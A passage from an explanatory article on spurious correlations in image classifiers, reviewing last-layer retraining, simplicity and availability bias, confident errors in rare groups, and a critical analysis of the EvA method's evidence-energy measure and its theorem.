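# Removing spurious bias by erasing the features that make a classifier most confident

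## Spurious features, groups and the last layer of a classifier

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a model's training data but is not what makes the label correct, so it may fail to predict the label in new data. Such patterns are common in image collections. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a tench show a fisherman holding the fish, and a network can score well on that class by detecting the fisherman. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives this example and a more worrying one, in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific metal tokens.

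Repairing such a model is fairly easy when someone has recorded which images carry the misleading pattern, and much harder otherwise. In *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, He, Xu and Yao (2025) propose EvA, which covers the harder case by erasing the internal features that add most to a classifier's confidence. However, a classifier can also be confident for good reasons, and how to distinguish these from spurious ones without annotations remains an open question.

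### From image to prediction

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. For example, an image might show a gull in front of a bamboo forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

The network processes this image in two stages. A feature extractor, which is a long stack of layers, turns the pixels into a vector of numbers, Z. Each position in the vector is a channel, and the number that a given image produces there is the channel's activation. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, Z has 2,048 channels. The second stage is a single linear layer, the last in the network, which gives each class a score known as a logit:

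logits = WZ + b

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per channel, and b holds one constant per class. For class k the formula reads

logitₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ WₖᵢZᵢ

so every channel contributes a term of its own, its weight times its activation, and the logit is the sum of these terms plus the constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. Confidence means how strongly the model favours its prediction, and one can read it from the logits or from the probabilities.

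An invented example with two channels shows how the sum can produce the wrong class. One channel responds to the gull's bill, with activation 2, and the other to trees, with activation 3. Both constants are zero. If the weights for "waterbird" are 1 and −1 and those for "landbird" are −1 and 1, the waterbird logit is 2 − 3 = −1 and the landbird logit is −2 + 3 = 1. Softmax then gives "landbird" a probability of about 88%, even though Z contains the evidence of the bill, because the term for the trees is larger.

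### Core features, spurious features and groups

The bill in this example is a core feature, which means it is related to the label wherever the classifier is used. The trees are a spurious feature because they are correlated with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In a small mathematical model by He and colleagues, an input has a core part and a spurious part. The label depends on the core part everywhere, y = βx_core + noise. The spurious part depends on the label in the training data, x_spu = γᵀy + noise, but is only noise at test time. Each channel in this model is a weighted sum of the two parts, so channels can be spurious to different degrees. A real channel may likewise respond to both trees and bills.

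Researchers track the problem by sorting images into groups. Each group combines a class with a value of the spurious attribute, such as waterbirds on land, and an image's group label records both the class and the attribute value. In the Waterbirds training set, Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of the birds in each class on the matching background and 5% on the opposite one.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Background alone gives |
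|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | the right label |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | the wrong label |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | the wrong label |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | the right label |

Kirichenko and colleagues and He and colleagues both print these counts in an order that does not match their lists of group names. He and colleagues, for example, list 184 waterbirds on land and 56 landbirds on water. Those two counts are swapped, since in the original construction 184 is 5% of the 3,682 landbirds and 56 is 5% of the 1,113 waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues themselves name waterbirds on land as the smallest group.

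The 240 images in the two small groups are bias-conflicting examples. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines an example as bias-conflicting if a rule based on the spurious attribute misclassifies it, and as bias-aligned if the rule classifies it correctly.

A classifier that looked only at the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. One that misclassified every waterbird on land and made no other mistake would be 98.8% accurate. Because average accuracy can be high even when a model fails on an entire group, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately.

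Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training set, which does little to protect a rare group. The 56 waterbirds on land supply just over 1% of the terms in that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, it reached an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network had fitted every training image, including those in the rare groups, so its failures appeared only on new images.

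### Three other datasets

He and colleagues also test EvA on three other datasets, each with a different kind of link between label and spurious feature.

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. The training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. Women make up 94.3% of the blond people (the main text of He and colleagues gives over 99%, which does not match the counts in their appendix). About a quarter of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. Gender therefore predicts the label less reliably than the background does in Waterbirds, but being male is still strong evidence against being blond.

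Nam and colleagues assembled Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), a collection of photographs of six actions. The 1,941 training images show each action in its typical place: climbing on a rock wall, diving underwater, fishing at the water's surface, racing on a paved track, throwing on a playing field and vaulting against the sky. The 654 evaluation images show the same actions in other settings.

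Colored MNIST is a set of tinted handwritten digits. In the version that He and colleagues use, the training set contains 1,024 zeros, all red, and 1,024 ones, all green, while the test set mixes the colours evenly across the two digits. Nam and colleagues use a harder variant with ten digits and ten colours, in which between 0.5% and 5% of the training images don't have their digit's usual colour, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

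Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on what people want the model to do. BAR and the two-digit Colored MNIST have no bias-conflicting training examples, so this information has to come from outside the training data. Nothing in 2,048 red zeros and green ones shows that the target is the digit rather than the colour. Similarly, *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) notes that BAR's images and annotations could be identical if the task were to recognise places. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task on Waterbirds by training a network to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% once they had removed the birds.

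### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can learn what a waterbird looks like and still fail on waterbirds in forests. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on their own version of Waterbirds. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network whose training set contained no bias-conflicting images went from 38.4% to 94%.

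They also fed the trained network each bird alone and each background alone, and found that the two logits added up to approximately the logit for the full image. The network evidently processes bird and background almost independently and sums the results in the last layer, much as in the two-channel example above. If so, most of the bias comes from the weights W, and one can correct it without changing the feature extractor.

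Last-layer retraining does exactly that. The version that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced bears the name Deep Feature Reweighting, or DFR, and runs as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, biased training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the last layer.
3. Take a separate set of images with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
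4. Compute Z for these images and fit a new W and b by logistic regression.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced set, a forest appears equally often with gulls and woodpeckers, so weight on the trees no longer reduces the loss. If the refit shrank the tree weights in the invented example from 1 to 0.2 in magnitude, the waterbird logit would become 1.4 and the landbird logit −1.4, and the classifier would give the gull a probability of about 94% of being a waterbird.

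DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to minimise the loss on the worst group and needs a group label for every training image. In the same comparison, it scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. DFR also lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, as expected when a model stops using a cue that helps on most images.

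The balanced set for Waterbirds contains only about 500 images, but it is used to fit weights for 2,048 channels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds drops to 87.7%. When they retrained all the layers from scratch on the same small set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

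DFR can only reweight features that the feature extractor already provides. The networks behind the main results were pretrained on ImageNet. Starting from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA. A perfect correlation in the training data can also weaken the core features. On a five-class Colored MNIST in which colour always matched the class, ERM scored 0% on the worst group and DFR 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without any correlation. In most of these tests, the network still learns the core features through ordinary training, but sometimes less well.

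### The cost of group labels

Step 3 of the procedure requires knowing the group of each image in the balanced set. The makers of Waterbirds knew the groups because they chose the backgrounds themselves, and CelebA has annotations for 40 attributes of every face, including gender. Ordinary photo collections don't come with this information.

Nam and colleagues point out that labelling a bias is slow and expensive because the people who label it must first understand it. Discovering the bias can take even more effort. They give the example of ImageNet classifiers, which tend to rely on texture and neglect shape. Researchers discovered this only after synthesising images with altered textures and studying how trained networks responded.

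BAR illustrates the labour involved. Its images had no labels for place, so Nam and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer yes-or-no questions about each picture and draw a box around the part that showed the setting. This separated typical scenes from atypical ones for six known pairs of action and place, but it did not produce a place label for each atypical scene. It also would not have caught a spurious feature that the designers had not thought of, such as clothing.

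The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute that might be spurious. In one trial on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues combined five such attributes with hair colour, which made 64 groups. Someone who does not know which attribute is spurious cannot assemble a group-balanced set, and must work out which channels to distrust using only the trained network and its biased data.

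## Why high confidence might mark a spurious feature

He and colleagues start from an observation in earlier work: when a network makes a prediction with very high confidence, there is a high probability that a spurious correlation is involved. One of their sources for this is a paper on the feature sieve, a method that suppresses simple features during training. Turning the observation into a rule for choosing channels takes an argument with four steps:

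1. Ordinary training puts the most weight on the cue that is least noisy or simplest.
2. Spurious cues are often less noisy or simpler than core cues.
3. Heavily weighted cues contribute the most to the network's confidence.
4. The channels that contribute the most to confidence are therefore probably spurious.

Steps 1 and 3 would also apply to a dataset without spurious features. Only step 2 links confidence to spuriousness, so the conclusion can be no more reliable than the claim that spurious cues are easier.

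### How noise sets the weights

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) analyzes ordinary training in the small mathematical model described earlier, which He and colleagues later adopted. The outcome depends on the model's two noise terms.

The core noise is the difference between the label y and the core signal βx_core. It has variance η²_core and covers whatever the core feature doesn't determine about the label, such as labelling mistakes. The spurious noise has variance η²_spu, which is large if the spurious feature often doesn't match the label in training. At test time, the spurious feature consists only of this noise.

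Each part of the input gives an estimate of the label. The core estimate misses y by the core noise, and the spurious estimate misses it by the spurious noise. If a model gives weight w to the spurious estimate and 1 − w to the core estimate, its mean squared error on the training data is

(1 − w)²η²_core + w²η²_spu

The error is smallest when

w = η²_core / (η²_core + η²_spu)

and this is the solution that ERM reaches with unlimited data. The noisier the core cue, the more weight goes to the spurious one. The table works this out for noise variances of 0.9 and 0.1 and then swaps them. It assumes that the core signal, βx_core, has mean 0 and variance 1.

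| | Core noise 0.9, spurious noise 0.1 | Core noise 0.1, spurious noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the spurious cue | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the core cue | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Training error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Test error | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| Test error using the core cue alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the first column, the model does barely better at test time than one that always predicts zero, whose error would be 1.90. In the second column, the spurious correlation does almost no harm. The training error is the same in both. The formula depends only on the two amounts of noise, not on whether the dominant cue is core or spurious.

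Ye and colleagues tested the role of noise on images by flipping some labels. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further by ERM, and compared how well a refitted last layer performed on the features from before and after this training. One dataset was Dominoes, in which each image stacks a photograph of an object (core) on top of a handwritten digit (spurious). On Dominoes, ERM training improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the core noise was smaller than the spurious noise. As the core noise grew relative to the spurious noise, the gain became a loss of up to 12 points.

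Waterbirds showed a similar reversal. ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped and lowered it by 5.5 points when the core noise was 10%. Training was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the spurious noise of 5% and close to the turning point the theory predicts. On CelebA the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but did not become a loss, even though Ye and colleagues had removed images to bring the spurious noise down to 6%. These results measure the weights only indirectly, through how much of the core feature remains after training, but they support the idea that relative noise affects what a network learns.

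Waterbirds without flipped labels has a core noise of 0% and a spurious noise of 5%. The formula therefore gives the background a weight of zero, yet the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues misclassified 40% of the images in its worst group. Ye and colleagues put the spurious noise in CelebA at 42% (the training counts given earlier imply 45%), so the formula would give gender little weight there too. In BAR and the two-digit Colored MNIST, the spurious feature always matches the label in training. If the labels are also correct, both noise levels are zero, and every split of the weight between the core and spurious features fits the data perfectly.

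None of the four datasets clearly has less spurious noise than core noise. He and colleagues assume in their theorem that spurious noise is lower, and they treat this as equivalent to the training data being biased. But Waterbirds is biased and doesn't meet the condition, so something other than label noise must lead networks to rely on the background.

### Simple cues and available cues

One possible explanation is simplicity. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could measure how simple each feature was. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

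One of Shah and colleagues' datasets had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which ones a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which broke its link to the label. The network's ability to tell the classes apart fell to chance when they did this to the linear feature, but didn't change when they did it to all 49 others. Likewise, when images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, the network used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

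The networks preferred simple features even when this made them less accurate. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature ambiguous for 10% of the examples, so a classifier that used it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. The networks still relied on it exclusively, although any of the 5-slab features would have allowed 100%. This resembles Waterbirds, where the background matches the label 95% of the time and the bird always does.

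These datasets are artificial, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Earlier researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they had to construct data in which the features were obvious. Morwani and colleagues give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than a ResNet-50.

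Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory by Pezeshki and colleagues in which a network trained with the usual classification loss learns some predictive features but misses others. This is plausible because each training example's gradient with respect to the logit of the correct class is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and 1. At the start of training on two classes, the gap is about 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised the probability to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and the example contributes one-fiftieth as much to learning any other feature. If the background is enough to classify 95% of the images, those images soon contribute little to learning about the birds.

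Hermann and colleagues object that this theory combines two properties in a single measure of a feature's "strength". They separate predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the correct training label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In their synthetic data, they make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor or by placing fewer nonlinear transformations between it and the input. They compare how much a trained network relies on the more available feature with how much the statistically best classifier would. The difference is the shortcut bias, which runs from −1 to 1.

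When two features were each 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. They also favoured a less predictive feature if it was much more available. The bias was greater in deeper networks. In another test, a ResNet-18 classified images that contained a circle and a square, with each shape's colour indicating the label. The network was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. Since a background usually covers more pixels than a bird, size alone might explain part of the problem in Waterbirds.

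Hermann and colleagues derived how predictivity and availability trade off in a very wide network with a single hidden layer. If the layer uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which increases with predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 24% more available. The derivation involves several approximations, so the exact figure matters less than the direction of the effect. In a linear network, availability has no effect.

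The last result matters for EvA because its theory uses a linear network, which includes noise but not availability, and availability seems to be the main factor in Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues sampled training sets from Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds fell far more than it would have for the statistically best classifier. Accuracy on these images rose again when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

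### Is the easy cue the spurious one?

The experiments on simplicity and availability provide good evidence that networks rely too much on easy cues, but they don't by themselves show that spurious cues tend to be easy. Hermann and colleagues remark that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, though "spurious" often refers to an accident in how the data was assembled and "shortcut" to a feature that models pick up easily. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one based on a comparison between two features. If "shortcut" means the easier of two cues, networks favour shortcuts by definition. Whether the easier cue fails outside the training data is a separate, empirical question. In Kirichenko and colleagues' reversed version of Waterbirds,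 for instance, the large, colourful, easily extracted background is the core feature.

Simple features are also often the right ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often see a bias towards simple functions as a benefit because it helps networks generalise. It also reports that this bias can be harmful even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, only because some groups are more complex for the model than others. A network might then be most confident about a group because that group is easy to classify, and its confidence would not indicate a spurious feature.

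The choice of benchmarks may also make the link between high confidence and spurious features look stronger than it is. Researchers study Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST because ordinary training fails on them, which happens when a spurious cue is easy enough to compete with the core one. A dataset with a faint, complicated spurious feature that networks ignore would not become a benchmark for removing spurious features. There is no count of how often the easiest cue in an ordinary dataset is spurious. This selection matters less to someone who already knows that a network fails on some group and wants to find out why.

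### Confident errors in rare groups

The argument also requires a heavily used cue to produce confidence even when the cue is wrong. This is partly arithmetic, because each channel adds its weight times its activation to the logit, so a channel with a large weight contributes a lot only if it is also active. The rest depends on evidence from real networks. Some of the best comes from work on selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold.

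Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured confidence for two classes as

½ log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the predicted class. This equals half the difference between the two logits. The gull in the earlier example, which the classifier called a landbird with logits of 1 and −1, would have a confidence of 1. Jones and colleagues then define the margin as the confidence if the prediction is correct and minus the confidence if it is wrong, so the gull's margin is −1.

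They trained ordinary models on five datasets with known spurious correlations. On all five, average accuracy rose as they raised the threshold and kept only the more confident predictions. In the worst group, the results varied:

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | Mixed |
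| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On CelebA, the more confident the network was about an image in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the questions, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. In every dataset, the worst group had disproportionately many high-confidence errors.

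Low accuracy alone accounts for some of this pattern. Jones and colleagues prove that for a common type of symmetric margin distribution, which includes the normal distribution, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. In CelebA's worst group, it started below 50%. But the errors don't seem to come just from images that are hard to read. When they trained models with group DRO, which uses the group labels, the margins in the worst group looked much like those in other groups, and confident predictions became more accurate in every group.

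In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show how confident errors arise. Each point has a core value, whose sign determines the label exactly, and a spurious value. They fitted a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, and measured confidence by a point's distance from the boundary. When the two values are correlated in training, most points lie along a diagonal and the boundary tilts, creating a large region where the classifier is confident but wrong.

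For example, suppose the boundary has tilted so far that the classifier adds the two values and checks the sign of the sum. A typical training point with values of 0.5 and 0.5 lies 0.7 units from the boundary, on the correct side. A point with a core value of 1 and a spurious value of −3 also belongs to the positive class, but it lies 1.4 units inside the negative region. The misclassified point is therefore twice as far from the boundary as the correctly classified one. The core value in this simulation has no noise, so confident errors can occur even when the core cue is not the noisier one.

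Shah and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. Ideally, a network would be very confident only if all the predictive features agreed. The networks they tested remained confident even when several complex features contradicted the simple one.

This evidence supports the claim that a spurious cue can produce high confidence by itself, but it is much weaker support for inferring a spurious cue from high confidence. Jones and colleagues found that confident predictions were more accurate on average in every dataset, and most of those predictions involved images where the spurious and core features agreed. They also measured confidence for whole predictions, whereas EvA has to divide a prediction's confidence among the channels and decide which channels are spurious.

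### The theorem behind evidence energy

He and colleagues support this last inference with a theorem about evidence energy, their estimate of how much a channel adds to confidence. Lower evidence energy means a larger contribution. They begin with a lemma about the whole model, which states that if the spurious noise is smaller than the core noise, the spurious part of the input contributes more to the output than the core part does, in both squared mean and variance.

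The claim about the means follows directly from the ERM weights. On average, the spurious part contributes η²_core / (η²_core + η²_spu) times the mean label, and the core part contributes η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu) times the mean label. With noise variances of 0.9 and 0.1, the spurious contribution is nine times as large. After a swap, the core contribution is nine times as large. (If the mean label is zero, both contributions average zero and the strict inequality fails, but this does not arise within a single class whose label has a nonzero value.)

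The claim about the variances is also correct, although the printed proof has two mistakes. It includes the core noise in the variance of the core contribution, where it doesn't belong, and leaves it out of the variance of the spurious contribution. If S is the variance of the core signal, the correct values are

core: w_core² S

spurious: w_spu² (S + η²_core + η²_spu)

where w_core and w_spu are the two ERM weights. The spurious variance is larger whenever the spurious weight is. However, the last line of the proof states that the spurious variance is smaller, which contradicts both the lemma and the formulas printed just above it.

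The theorem then compares two channels, a and b. Each channel's contribution to the class score is the sum of a core part and a spurious part. Suppose that the spurious part is larger in channel a. The theorem states that if the spurious noise is also smaller than the core noise, channel a has the lower evidence energy with a probability greater than one half. The main steps are:

1. Channel a has the lower energy exactly when its total contribution is larger than that of channel b.
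2. Let t be the amount by which the spurious part of a exceeds the spurious part of b. The total for a is then larger unless the core part of b exceeds the core part of a by t or more.
3. The proof takes the difference between the core parts to be normally distributed around zero.
4. A normal variable centred on zero is below any positive number t with a probability greater than one half.

These steps do not depend on the noise condition, because the probability exceeds one half for every positive t, whatever the two noise variances are. The argument therefore also works with "core" and "spurious" exchanged. If channel a has the larger core part, and the difference between the spurious parts is normally distributed around zero, then with probability greater than one half a again has the larger total and so the lower evidence energy.

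What the noise does change is how far above one half each probability lies. If the differences between the channels are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_spu and σ_core, the exact probability for a channel with the larger spurious part is

½ + arctan(σ_spu / σ_core) / π

and the probability for a channel with the larger core part has the ratio turned upside down. The two always add up to 1.5. With the corrected variances from the lemma and S = 1, they come out as follows:

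| Noise variances | Larger spurious part gives lower energy | Larger core part gives lower energy |
|---|---|---|
| Core 0.9, spurious 0.1 | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Core 0.5, spurious 0.5 | 80.4% | 69.6% |
| Core 0.1, spurious 0.9 | 55.0% | 95.0% |

Low evidence energy strongly indicates a spurious channel in the first row but a core channel in the last row, where erasing the channels with the lowest energy would mostly remove genuine evidence. The theorem's "greater than one half" holds in all three rows, so separating spurious channels from core ones depends entirely on the noise assumption.

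The printed proof also ends by assuming that the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the opposite of what the theorem assumes. This seems to be more than a misprint in one line. The final integral swaps the standard deviations of the core and spurious differences, which makes the extra term added to one half positive only under the reversed condition. Swapping them back restores the theorem's condition. The proof also evaluates part of the integral as 0.5 when it should be 0.75 after conditioning on a positive t, but this mistake makes the stated result weaker than it needs to be.

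Two of the assumptions are harder to repair. The proof assigns each channel the variance of the whole network's core contribution, which is a sum over all channels. It also treats the core parts of two channels as independent, although both are computed from the same input. EvA averages evidence energy over all training images of a class, so the comparison between two given channels has a fixed answer once the data are unlimited. The theorem's probability therefore makes sense only if we imagine drawing the channels themselves at random, but the theorem doesn't model how core and spurious parts vary from channel to channel.

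*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar linear model for a related method, and also assumes that the core noise is far greater than the spurious noise, to make the spurious correlation easy to learn. Neither paper estimates the two noises on a real dataset. "Noise" could be read more loosely as how hard a cue is to extract, which would take the availability of backgrounds into account and fit Waterbirds better. But the formula for the ERM weights would then no longer follow from the model, and one would need another way to show that the spurious cue is easier to extract.

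In this model, the noise conditions that make evidence energy best at identifying spurious channels also leave the weakest core features for the layer refitted after erasure. Ye and colleagues prove that when the core noise is larger than the spurious noise, refitting the last layer leaves the test error above the best achievable level, even if the refit uses data without the spurious correlation. The gap can grow in proportion to η²_core / η²_spu, because the learned features contain too little of the core signal.

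## Measuring how much a channel adds to confidence

To decide which channels to distrust, He and colleagues score every channel for each class. They start with energy, a single number computed from all of an input's logits, and estimate how much each channel contributes to it.

### Energy

The energy of an input x is

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x) / T)

where fₖ(x) is the logit of class k and T is a positive constant called the temperature, which is 1 in everything below. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit. The misclassified gull from the earlier example, with logits of 1 and −1, has an energy of −1.13. With logits of 5 and −5 it would have an energy of −5.00. Low energy therefore means that at least one class has a high score.

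Liu, Owens and colleagues argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) that ordinary training lowers energy on the training data. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. If the logits could change independently, a small step would lower the energy whenever the network already gave the correct class a probability above one half. So energy tends to fall as a network fits its training images, and He and colleagues interpret low energy as high confidence.

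This is not quite the same as a high probability. The two quantities are related by

log(highest probability) = E(x) + highest logit

and they can diverge. Liu and colleagues compare an image from a network's own test set with an image from an unrelated dataset. The network's highest probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Similarly, adding 10 to both of the gull's logits would lower the energy from −1.13 to −11.13 and leave the probability at 88%. Energy depends on how large the logits are, while probability depends only on the gaps between them. Jones and colleagues used the gap in their study of confident errors, so their results don't automatically carry over to energy.

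### From energy to evidence energy

Raising the activation Zᵢ of channel i by a small amount changes the logit of each class k by Wₖᵢ times that amount. Raising that logit in turn lowers the energy at a rate of pₖ, the probability of class k. Adding up over the classes gives the gradient of the energy:

∂E/∂Zᵢ = −Σₖ pₖWₖᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by Zᵢ gives a linear estimate of how much the energy would change if the channel went from zero to its actual activation. For an image of class k, He and colleagues keep only that class's own term:

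evidence energy for one image = −pₖWₖᵢZᵢ

Averaging this over all training images of class k gives the evidence energy of channel i for class k, which is most negative for the channels that add the most to the class's logit.

The probabilities in the omitted terms sum to 1 − pₖ. If pₖ is 0.95, these terms make little difference unless another class has a very large weight on the channel. They matter more when the network is uncertain about an image. Suppose two classes have opposite weights, W and −W, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. The full gradient is zero because raising one logit and lowering the other by the same amount has no first-order effect on the energy, but the term for the class with weight W is still −0.5W.

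Energy has a practical advantage over probability as a starting point. With two classes, the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the activation is 1 − pₖ times the difference between the channel's weights for the two classes. Since 1 − pₖ is 0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999, a measure based on probability would give almost no weight to the images on which the network is most confident. Evidence energy gives them nearly full weight. However, it ignores whether a channel also supports the other class. A channel with a weight of 2 for both classes can have low evidence energy for each, even though its terms cancel in the softmax and it has no effect on the prediction.

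When pₖ is close to 1, as it usually is on images that a network has fitted well, evidence energy is approximately minus the weight times the mean activation. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) used the product of weight and mean activation before EvA, calling it "feature importance" and describing it as a feature's average contribution to a class logit.

### Activation, contribution and confidence

Measuring how much a channel adds to confidence is different from looking for active channels. In an invented example with four channels, suppose pₖ is 0.95 for every training image of the class.

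| Channel | Weight | Mean activation | Mean contribution to the logit | Evidence energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −2.85 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1.43 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.95 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.48 |

Channel 3 is the most active, but the last layer gives it little weight. Channel 1 contributes three times as much to the logit as channel 3 and has the lowest evidence energy, so it would be erased first. Channels 2 and 4 are equally active, but one is evidence for the class and the other is evidence against it, a difference that can't be seen from activation alone.

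The numbers are estimates of how much removing each channel changes the energy. We can check the estimate for channel 1 on a typical image with these activations, two classes and constants of zero. The class's logit is 5.0, and a probability of 0.95 implies that the other class's logit is about 2.06. If we remove channel 1 and hold the other logit fixed, the class's logit falls to 2.0 and the energy rises by 2.33, less than the estimated 2.85. The probability of the class falls from 95% to 49%.

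Confidence, by contrast, is a property of the whole prediction. Every channel has the same pₖ on a given image, so pₖ can't change the channels' order on that image. If the probability in the example were 0.60 throughout, the evidence energies would be −1.80, −0.90, −0.60 and +0.30, in the same order as before. Confidence affects the ranking only when the energies are averaged over images, because confident images count for slightly more. A network can also reach high confidence by adding hundreds of small terms, and then no single channel would stand out.

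Evidence energy therefore mainly measures contribution and doesn't show whether the largest contributors are spurious. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi asked people a closely related question. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five features with the highest importance and showed Mechanical Turk workers the images that activated each feature most strongly. The workers judged whether the feature was part of the main object. Five workers assessed each feature, and the majority decided (*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, 2022).

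Singla and Feizi judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious. Erasing the top five features of every class in their network would mostly have removed features of the objects themselves. The result may not transfer exactly to the networks in EvA, because Singla and Feizi's network was trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, which may lead it to learn different features. But the dataset they used, ImageNet, is closer to an ordinary dataset than Waterbirds is, since nobody designed it to contain a particular spurious correlation.

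### Consistency

He and colleagues propose a second measure for cases where unbiased data are available. For each channel and class, they collect the activations on the training images of that class and on the unbiased images of the same class. Consistency is minus the distance between these two distributions:

consistency = −d(training activations, unbiased activations)

The distance d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount that the values in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. For example, if a channel's activations are 1, 2 and 3 on three training images and 0, 1 and 2 on three unbiased images, each value has to move by 1, so the distance is 1 and the consistency is −1. A channel with identical distributions has a consistency of 0, the highest possible value.

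In Waterbirds, a channel that responds to water is active on most training images of waterbirds but on only about half the waterbirds in a balanced set, so its consistency is low. A channel that responds only to bills should have nearly the same activations in both sets.

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues makes this precise in their linear model. If g_spu is the weight that a channel gives to the spurious part of the input, channel a is more consistent than channel b exactly when

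|g_spu E[x_spu]| for channel a < |g_spu E[x_spu]| for channel b

where E[x_spu] is the mean of the spurious feature for the class in the training data.

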